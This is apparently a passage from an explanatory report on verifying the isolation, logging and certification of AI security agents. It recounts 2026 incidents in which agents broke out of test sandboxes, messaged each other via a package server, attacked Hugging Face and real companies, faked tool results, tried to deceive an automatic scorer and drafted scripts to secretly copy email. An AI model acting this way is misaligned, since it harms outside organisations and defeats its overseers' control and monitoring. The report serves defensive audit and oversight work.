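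The utility can reduce the problem by building test cases from genuine alerts, using the live agent's tools and file names, and running some tests unannounced during normal shifts. It can also compare the agent's logs from tests with those from ordinary work. If the agent tries forbidden queries ten times as often in one as in the other, the test results probably don't carry over to ordinary work. Even with these measures, the agent may still be able to tell the difference. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes a recommendation to NIST that researchers develop new methods for dealing with evaluation awareness in agents.

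Boundary tests are mostly unaffected by whether the agent thinks it is being watched, because a gateway with fixed rules handles a forbidden request the same way in either case. The exception is a test that uses a model as the attacker. If that model held back, the boundary would look stronger than it is.

### Results that go out of date

A clean red-team result can lose its value even if the operator changes nothing, because attackers get better models. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A company that had tested a similar network with Sol would have got a clean result,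 but within months a newer model could have broken in.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that favoured the attacker: disabled safeguards, no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake that gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's security, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

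A test's time limit also affects its result. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of them before they succeeded. The report of any automated red-team test should state the attacking model, its time limit and its budget.

Changes to the agent can also invalidate a result. The utility should repeat the red-team test after any change to the model, the standing instructions, the tools or the permissions. Repeating the old attacks shows whether a known weakness has returned, and new ones can reveal weaknesses that the change introduced. For Astra, OpenAI reports rerunning jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods and carrying out new rounds of automated attacks.

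The company that hosts the utility's model may change it without the utility knowing. The contract should require notice of changes, and the utility can also check for them by running the same 200 harmless test attacks every week. If two attacks usually succeed but 15 succeed one week, something has almost certainly changed. The utility can then suspend the agent's quarantine requests until a full retest with little disruption, because staff can still use the manual procedure.

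## What did the isolation failures of 2026 reveal about the checks?

Red teams try to disprove isolation claims. In 2026, agents disproved such claims by accident several times, mostly in the environments where AI companies train and test their models. Each case shows what a company believed about its isolation, which assumption was wrong, how long the mistake went unnoticed and what investigators could later establish from the records.

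### OpenAI's package server

The largest case involved ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability, so safety depended on the test environment. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection and got software packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory.

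The agents were supposed to be unable to reach the internet or one another. Both limits depended on the package server, Artifactory, which many agents logged in to with the same credential. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by an outside research organisation, notes that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw, so the claim that they were isolated from each other was false from the start. Agents also found flaws in the server that let them reach the internet.

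| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the package server | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this date, an internal team saw the notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
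| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | Responders found the compromise, took the server offline and revoked credentials |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | Restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

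About 40 days passed between the internal team's observation and the first action that interrupted the agents. Detection and diagnosis both worked on 27 June, when the responders traced the alert to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The responders had enough information to reject the claim that the agents were isolated, but they let the evaluation continue.

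OpenAI has since begun to define which findings staff must escalate, which suggests that the responders had no clear rule to apply. Under its new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The utility could adopt the same default for its agent with little disruption, because its analysts can handle alerts without the agent.

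The July repair was also incomplete. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. This closed the known routes, but nobody had shown that there were no others, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again, and they soon set up a new message board by a different method.

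### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They combined these with flaws in the company's systems to run their own code on 41 production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

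An alert about unusual account activity on the package server, raised at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, led OpenAI to its own agents. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine that ran the package server. OpenAI reports that these actions on its own systems were not part of the attack on Hugging Face.

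The utility aims to suspend its agent within one minute, but its drills use events that the analyst can easily connect to the agent. At OpenAI, staff first had to work out what was causing the strange activity. To be realistic, some drills should begin with an ambiguous symptom, such as an unfamiliar login on a server the agent can reach, and the measured response time should include the time it takes to identify the cause.

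### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its logs recorded the intruder's actions but not who had authorized them. The connection to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. An auditor with only one company's records would have struggled to explain the attack.

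METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits having suspected that earlier reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled account of something more ordinary.

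To check the records for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had pieces missing. Other weaknesses affect what the records can prove:

- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false tool results. Agents had altered the software that ran their commands, so the transcript recorded a false result. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this method.
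- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the server. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.
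- There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The review was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response from the review. The accounts of the May warning and the decision on 27 June therefore come from OpenAI alone.

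The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Both explanations rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning, so neither is proven.

### A record that nobody used in time

Much of the evidence was on OpenAI's own systems before the attack, with the first note dating from 12 May. The transcripts were even more revealing, since agents often wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI could later reconstruct a great deal, so it had at least part of what auditability requires. But nobody read enough of the record in time to protect Hugging Face.

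OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its ability to find such behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June.

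Outside reviewers should have more access next time. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and assessors may get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems. These assessments could cover some of the questions the August review left out, depending on what each assessor is allowed to see and publish.

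### Environments that were open by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the evaluations mentioned earlier, a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular, left the test machines online although Claude's instructions described an offline simulation. The agents therefore did not have to break through a barrier.

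In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public package registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model, used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

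The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 evaluation runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Without the incident at OpenAI, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

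Transcripts existed for these runs too, but an ordinary sample would probably have missed the problem. The incidents involved six runs in 141,006. An auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. An even chance of finding at least one would have required reading roughly 15,000. A single connection test from a misconfigured machine would have taken far less work.

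A "no internet" instruction in a prompt reflects only its writer's belief that the agent is isolated, so it isn't evidence of isolation. It doesn't change a firewall or disconnect a cable. An auditor who found the same instruction in 1,000 prompts still wouldn't have tested the assumption they all repeat.

The false instruction also weakened the models' restraint. Mythos 5 recognised early that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and treated later signs of real activity as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real but carried on, and the research model was the only one to stop for that reason.

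The isolation claim was false, whatever the cause of the incidents. Anthropic regards them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The misconfiguration supports this view, but the behaviour of Opus 4.7 counts against it.

Meta and Google also had test environments with internet access that they believed were closed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, said its models had hacked real systems in pre-release testing.

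### The Medicare portal and the September training run

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. ITPro describes the incident as hacking a government website.

The delay matters for evidence as well as for security. If the portal had kept its access logs for only 60 days, the relevant entries would have been gone by September. An affected organisation may need to know before the company responsible has finished investigating, so that it can save its own records. The utility should agree with its suppliers on a deadline for reporting a suspected incident, separate from the deadline for explaining it.

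In the September case, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS (name lookups) and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates this to 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run and by 25 September had announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

This happened less than four weeks after OpenAI's August report announced tighter limits on outgoing connections. The filter was evidently not a complete barrier. An announced repair is only a plan, so an auditor still has to test the system after the company makes the change.

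### Comparing the delays

| Case | Assumption that failed | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Agents could not reach one another or the internet | An internal team saw it; responders acted after an outage | About two weeks from the first note to the observation, then 40 days to the shutdown |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The July repair had closed the way out | An alert about other activity at OpenAI | Nine days from the first data disclosure to the link with OpenAI |
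| Anthropic's evaluations | The test machines had no internet access | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Roughly three months for the earliest incident |
| AISI's evaluation in July | Agents would use the open connection only as intended | General security monitoring | Three days |
| Medicare portal | The agent would stay out of systems it had no permission to use | OpenAI knew in August and the government in September | Between one and three months for OpenAI |
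| September training run | The DNS filter would block outside contact | OpenAI identified the run | At most five days |

Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after the attack on its servers began, a week before OpenAI made the connection. In these few cases, monitoring the network under attack or in use gave faster results than reviewing transcripts later. The delays are not strictly comparable, since some end when somebody noticed a problem and others when somebody understood or stopped it.

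The table can include only incidents that came to light, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. There may be many more incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. That number is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in severity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and that it wants companies to log them systematically.

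### How similar are ordinary deployments?

The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic could run code, their task was to attack computer systems, and the companies had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. The utility's alert agent, by contrast, has three narrow tools, and its task doesn't require breaking into anything. Its quarantine rules would stop many harmful requests even if the model behaved like OpenAI's.

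The networks are more alike than the tasks. Many companies have shared package servers, credentials that several programs use, and on-call staff who must decide whether an alert justifies stopping useful work. Their software may also be out of date. On 19 July, the agents took over a machine at OpenAI through a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. In mid-October, an OpenAI research system produced 948 working ways to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary Linux account, at an average cost of about $1,280 each, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). OpenAI concluded that a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on an unpatched system should be treated as having full control. A utility that runs scripts in containers on such a system can't rely on them for much protection.

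AI laboratories change their environments more often than utilities do. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a November Reuters report in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI researchers frequently modified internal test tools without rigorously reviewing the security of every change. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools.

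About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unusual research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards. One Sol agent reproduced a method of running code on a Hugging Face server, so the research model was not the only one able to do this.

The biggest difference between these agents and an alert agent was probably their incentives. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for using flaws in their environment to finish a task. An alert agent isn't taking a test, but its model may have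 learned similar habits in training.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products. This is encouraging, but the remaining risk depends on the original rate and the number of runs. If one run in ten had caused a compromise before, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000, so a company with 1,000 such runs a day would still expect about one compromise a day.

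Agents can also go wrong on tasks that aren't cyberattacks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, but is uncertain.

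OpenAI's agents probed their surroundings most often when a tool or connection they expected was missing or broken, a condition that preceded some of the failures. Ordinary faults can create the same condition in a utility. The security team can test how an agent responds by disabling the query tool on a copy of the agent, giving the copy an alert that it can't resolve without that tool, and recording every connection it attempts.

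## What do certificates and official rules attest?

Few buyers can run such an experiment on a supplier's agent, so they usually ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. The value of these documents depends on what the assessor examined, which may be a company's management process, its security controls, a piece of industrial equipment or an agent.

### Four kinds of assurance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. A certification body audits the organisation, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* outlines the requirements for that body's competence and impartiality. An auditor might check that the utility assessed the risks of its alert agent and made someone responsible for them. These checks are useful, but an organisation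 that passes them can still misconfigure a firewall.

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on an organisation's controls. The firm judges them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which cover security and, if the organisation chooses, subjects such as confidentiality and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a past period, often six or twelve months. Each organisation describes its own system and controls, so two reports may have little in common. Accountants call this work attestation, but it is unrelated to hardware attestation.

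IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for a manufacturer's development process, individual components and whole systems. Assessors can rate a product's security functions from 1, for protection against casual misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The requirements include network segmentation and protection of audit records. However, a certified firewall will not isolate a network if the utility configures it with the wrong rules. The main technical parts date from 2013 and 2019, before companies used language-model agents.

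AIUC-1 is specific to agents and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. An auditor examines the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that testing of the agent must include thousands of adversarial prompts. The whole process typically takes four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

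| Scheme | Who assesses | What they examine | How long the result holds | Do they test isolation directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How an organisation manages its AI | Usually three years, with yearly checks | No |
| SOC 2 | An independent accounting firm | The controls an organisation has described | One date (Type 1) or a past period (Type 2); buyers usually want a report from the last year | Only if a listed control concerns it |
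| IEC 62443 | A certification body or test laboratory | A development process, product or system | Depends on the scheme; a product certificate applies to stated versions | Partly: the equipment's security functions, but not the agent's permissions |
| AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor; AIUC issues the certificate | An agent's controls and its behaviour under attack | 12 months, with technical tests at least every three | Partly, and mainly through attacks on the agent's behaviour |

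AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what the utility wants to know, but its adversarial prompts mostly test whether the model resists an attacker. A buyer should ask whether the assessors also ran boundary tests. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 test scenarios. Even if 5,000 independent tests found no failures, they could not rule out with 95% confidence a failure rate of 0.06%, which would mean about 66 failures in a year of the utility's alerts.

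Most public descriptions of AIUC-1 come from companies with something to sell. Sensiba sells audits, Mindgard sells security testing and Fin sells a customer service agent. AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and offers insurance for agents. It has a reason to be strict, because as an insurer it may have to pay when a certified agent fails, but it also earns more if more companies pass.

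### One control through an audit

Suppose the utility hires an accounting firm to examine its controls from January to June for a Type 2 SOC 2 report. One of the listed controls is that the agent cannot alter its logs.

The auditor first checks the design by reading the network diagram, the list of accounts on the log service and the code that accepts new entries. She confirms that the agent has no access to the log service. But the loop program also keeps its own log on the agent's server, where the agent's software can change it, so the control as worded is false. The utility rewrites the control to cover only the records in the log service, which are the ones reviewers rely on.

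She then needs evidence that the control worked for all six months. Staff changed the log service's settings or accounts 60 times in that time. She selects 25 of these changes at random and checks that someone outside the agent's team approved each one. If three of the 60 lacked approval, her sample would have a 19% chance of missing all three, and if only one lacked approval, a 58% chance of missing it. A script could check all 60 for a recorded approval, which would leave her more time to judge whether the approvals made sense.

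A sample of approvals shows that staff followed a procedure, not that the barrier works. To test the barrier, a tester uses the agent's real credential on the agent's server and tries to change a log entry, delete one and log in as an administrator. The tester then repeats these attempts from the script sandbox. All of them should fail, while an ordinary entry from the gateway should still arrive. The tester also alters an entry in a copy of the log to check that the hash-chain verifier reports the change.

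The technical test in June succeeds, but the sample shows a problem from March. While repairing the backups, an engineer gave the agent's server an account that could delete log files, and removed it nine days later. Auditors call this an exception, a case in which a control did not work as described. To find out whether anyone used the account, the auditor compares the log with the hourly roots that the outside witness holds. They match, so nobody altered an entry after its root went to the witness, but someone could have removed an entry in the hour before.

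Finally, the auditor decides whether the exception is serious enough to qualify her opinion. She could reasonably decide that it isn't, in which case the report would open with a favourable opinion and mention the nine days only in a table of test results near the end. A careful reader therefore starts with that table. The report supports the claim that the agent could not alter the log service's records from January to June, apart from those nine days. It gives no evidence about July, and it doesn't show that the log was complete, because that was a different control.

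### A valid certificate for a different agent

Suppose instead that the utility bought its alert agent from a vendor with a valid AIUC-1 certificate. The vendor had the product assessed in its standard form, and the utility adapted it:

| | Agent that the auditor assessed | Agent that the utility runs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Version 3.0 | Version 3.2 |
| Model | The vendor's usual model | A newer model from another company |
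| Tools | Alert reader and computer query | The same two, plus quarantine requests |
| Location | The vendor's cloud service | The utility's own server |
| Logs | The vendor's log service | The utility's log service |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a certified agent, but no assessor has tested the quarantine tool, the new model or the utility's logs. Before buying, the utility should ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. It should also ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate may be months old.

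The other schemes have similar gaps. A company can limit its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to one department. A SOC 2 report can leave out a subcontractor's controls, so a favourable report on the vendor may not cover any controls at the company that hosts the model. These reports also list controls that the customer must operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. If the utility doesn't operate these controls, the auditor's conclusion may not hold for its deployment.

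### Advice from six security agencies

A buyer can also compare an agent with official guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with two cyber security agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document is advice, and no assessor checks compliance with it or issues certificates for it.

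The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker uses its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, software checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as disabling security updates to avoid reboots.
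- **Structural:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** several agents contribute to a result, and nobody can tell which one caused the error.

To isolate agents, the agencies recommend segmenting networks so that one agent's failure can't spread, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and controlling the points where agents hand work to one another. They want logs to cover tool use and results in a form people can read, exchanges between agents, and changes to identities and privileges.

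The agencies also ask for cryptographic attestation that an agent is running expected, unmodified code, and for a fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. The utility could use hardware attestation as evidence about the loop program's code, but not about the hosted model.

The strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The utility's agent doesn't clearly qualify, since it reads login records and can ask to quarantine a control-room workstation. The utility could reply that people make the final decision, and the agencies do recommend human approval before high-impact actions. They also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages. On the safest reading, the utility should start with alerts about office computers and add the control room only after it has evidence from that stage.

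The agencies acknowledge that evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real deployments. They say these weaknesses can make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". This is a serious objection to any certificate that rests on a model's answers to test prompts, but it applies much less to exhaustive tests of a gateway with fixed rules.

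The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis to find risks that tests of separate components miss. An analyst asks how each control action could cause harm if it were omitted, taken unnecessarily, taken at the wrong time, or continued for too long. For quarantine, this gives four cases in which every component might still work as designed: an infected computer stays connected, a healthy one goes offline, a workstation goes offline while an operator is using it to restore power, or a repaired computer stays disconnected.

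### What NIST has published

Many organisations already select their security measures from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of controls. One control, AU-9, covers protecting audit records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. An overlay for agents could turn AU-9 into a requirement that an agent's credential not give access to the log service.

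In August 2025, NIST proposed five AI overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed a draft for only one. That draft is an annotated outline on predictive AI, which estimates outcomes such as credit risk. For agents, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives general descriptions but no specific controls. An auditor can still apply the existing catalogue to an agent but has to decide how each control fits.

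In February 2026, NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) to support industry-led standards, work on open protocols, and research agent authentication and security evaluation. NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines. The initiative's page, which NIST last updated the day after the launch, lists no finished standard for agents, so auditors cannot yet certify agents against a standard from this initiative.

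After the summer's incidents, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued more concrete advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include validating the monitors and verifying containment before resuming an agent's activity after an incident. OpenAI's incomplete repair in July shows why verifying containment matters.

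The agencies define a "control incident" as one involving significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes harm from a prompt injection. A supplier could therefore truthfully report no control incidents in a year when attackers had misdirected its agent several times, so a buyer should ask about such attacks as well.

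NIST's guidance on records is also unfinished. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to issue guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and may update its log-management guidance.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its logging and cybersecurity duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Act's recitals gives a system for monitoring water pressure as an example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

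The utility's alert agent would therefore probably fall outside this category, even though an electricity company uses it. An agent that monitored transformers for overheating and cut their load to prevent a fire would probably fall inside it. The classification depends on the agent's intended purpose, so the utility would have to reconsider the classification if it gave the alert agent such a task.

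Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. The supplier and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 does not require a hash chain, an outside witness or a log service that the agent can't reach, so a utility that wants evidence its regulator can trust has to do more than the article requires.

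Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to change the system's use, outputs or performance. It covers poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which include prompt injection, although the article doesn't use that term. For critical infrastructure, suppliers normally assess their own compliance, so a declaration of conformity doesn't mean an independent laboratory has tried to break the agent's isolation.

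These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Until then, a supplier that claims compliance is describing its preparations. The utility can instead use the contract to require automatic logging and access to the records.

### When a change voids the evidence

Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The term covers an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A change can also void earlier tests and proofs, but some evidence survives, so the utility doesn't have to repeat everything:

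| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Red-team results and tests of how well monitors detect its mistakes | Gateway tests, firewall proofs and tests of log protection |
| New tool | Red-team results, gateway tests and the map of network routes | Tests of the hash chain |
| Wider permission | Red-team results, gateway tests and proofs about access rules | Attestation of the unchanged software |
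| Update to the log service | Tests of log protection and the approved software hashes | Red-team results for the agent |

Expanding an agent's permissions can make an acceptable weakness dangerous, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose a red team found that hidden instructions made the agent run pointless queries in 10% of attempts, and the utility accepted this because the queries only read data. If the utility later lets the query tool stop programs too, an attacker could use the same weakness to shut down security software, so the 10% success rate would no longer support the decision to accept it.

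Small changes can add up until a system no longer matches its certified configuration, without anyone having decided to leave it. In the agencies' example of a compromised procurement agent, the organisation had reviewed permissions only at deployment, and other agents had gradually begun to rely on the procurement agent's output. The utility can detect part of this drift from its audit log, because every entry includes the software version and hashes of the standing instructions and tool list. An auditor can search for the first entry where any of these differ from the assessed version. For the model, she has only the name and version that the hosting company reported.

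### Periodic certification or continuous authorisation

In periodic certification, an assessor examines the system at intervals, and each approval lasts until the next examination. Continuous authorisation lets the system operate only while regular, mostly automated checks show that stated conditions still hold. For example, the utility might require that the agent's configuration matches the approved version, that forbidden connections still fail, and that the witness has received the latest root of the log.

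The argument for continuous authorisation is that it checks changes sooner. If someone makes a faulty change at a random moment, the next yearly audit is six months away on average. AIUC-1's quarterly tests would shorten the average wait to about six weeks, and a daily check would shorten it to 12 hours. Speed matters more for agents because their models, tools and instructions can change many times a year.

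The case for periodic certification is that an outsider can question the conditions themselves. An automated check won't detect a missing rule, an approver who never reads the requests, or a network route that nobody put on the map. The operator also controls the checks and could weaken them after too many false alarms. If the utility ran 20 checks a day and each wrongly failed 1% of the time, at least one would fail wrongly on about 18% of days, and staff would soon want an exemption.

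A failed check must also trigger an automatic response, because staff may otherwise let the activity continue, as they did at OpenAI in June. The utility's gateway could block the agent's calls until a named person finds the cause.

The two approaches work best together, and the six agencies recommend both continuous evaluation and regular outside reviews. Daily checks can cover the facts that change quickly, and a yearly audit can cover the scope, the people and the checks themselves. The auditor should deliberately make one condition fail, for example by adding an unapproved but harmless tool to the agent's list, and see whether the gateway cuts off the agent. She should choose the condition and the date herself so that staff can't prepare for the test.

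## How is an agent verified in network defence and industrial control?

An auditor can confirm that the utility's gateway cuts off an agent whose configuration has changed. It is harder to decide how much the agent should be allowed to do during normal operation. If an agent's job is to defend a network, that job conflicts with strict isolation.

A defensive agent needs access to many data sources, because an intruder may leave traces scattered across login records, emails and firewall logs. But the agent's findings are also useful to an intruder. In its May advice on AI in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests using AI to link minor weaknesses into attack paths and to find actions that would trigger no alert, and anyone who stole those results would have a plan for an attack.

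The agent also has to read text that attackers wrote, because that text is evidence. An agent that investigates phishing has to open the phishing emails, whereas the utility could keep strangers' emails away from an agent that schedules maintenance. If the agent can also disconnect computers, an intruder who cannot reach a control-room workstation may try to trick the agent into taking that workstation offline.

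A defensive agent behaves much like an intruder because it queries many computers and looks for weaknesses. Staff may exempt it from detection rules to avoid constant alarms, but an attacker with its credential would then be exempt as well. The utility should exempt only the agent's known queries, so that anything else it does still raises an alarm.

### The Australian advice

In May, the Australian Signals Directorate advised that a person should approve any action that has a high impact or changes a system's state. An agent may act alone only if the action is narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. It is unclear whether quarantining a workstation counts as reversible. Staff can reconnect the workstation in a minute, but that won't repair a transformer damaged because an operator missed an overload warning while the screen was blank. The utility should therefore judge reversibility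 by the worst that could happen before the command is undone, not by how easily staff can undo it.

The directorate also asks organisations to guard against prompt injection wherever logs and other evidence enter an AI system, and to test each tool in their own environment with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity. The utility could build such a test from last month's alerts by deleting fields from some and planting instructions in others.

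In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a security operations centre gradually comes to trust an AI platform to suppress false alarms. The scenario ends well, but nobody sees the real alerts that such a platform wrongly suppresses, so trust could grow while mistakes accumulate. The utility can have analysts review a random sample of the alerts its agent closes. Suppose the agent closes 270 alerts a day. If analysts find no mistakes in a sample of 300 closed alerts, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or nearly three wrongly closed alerts a day.

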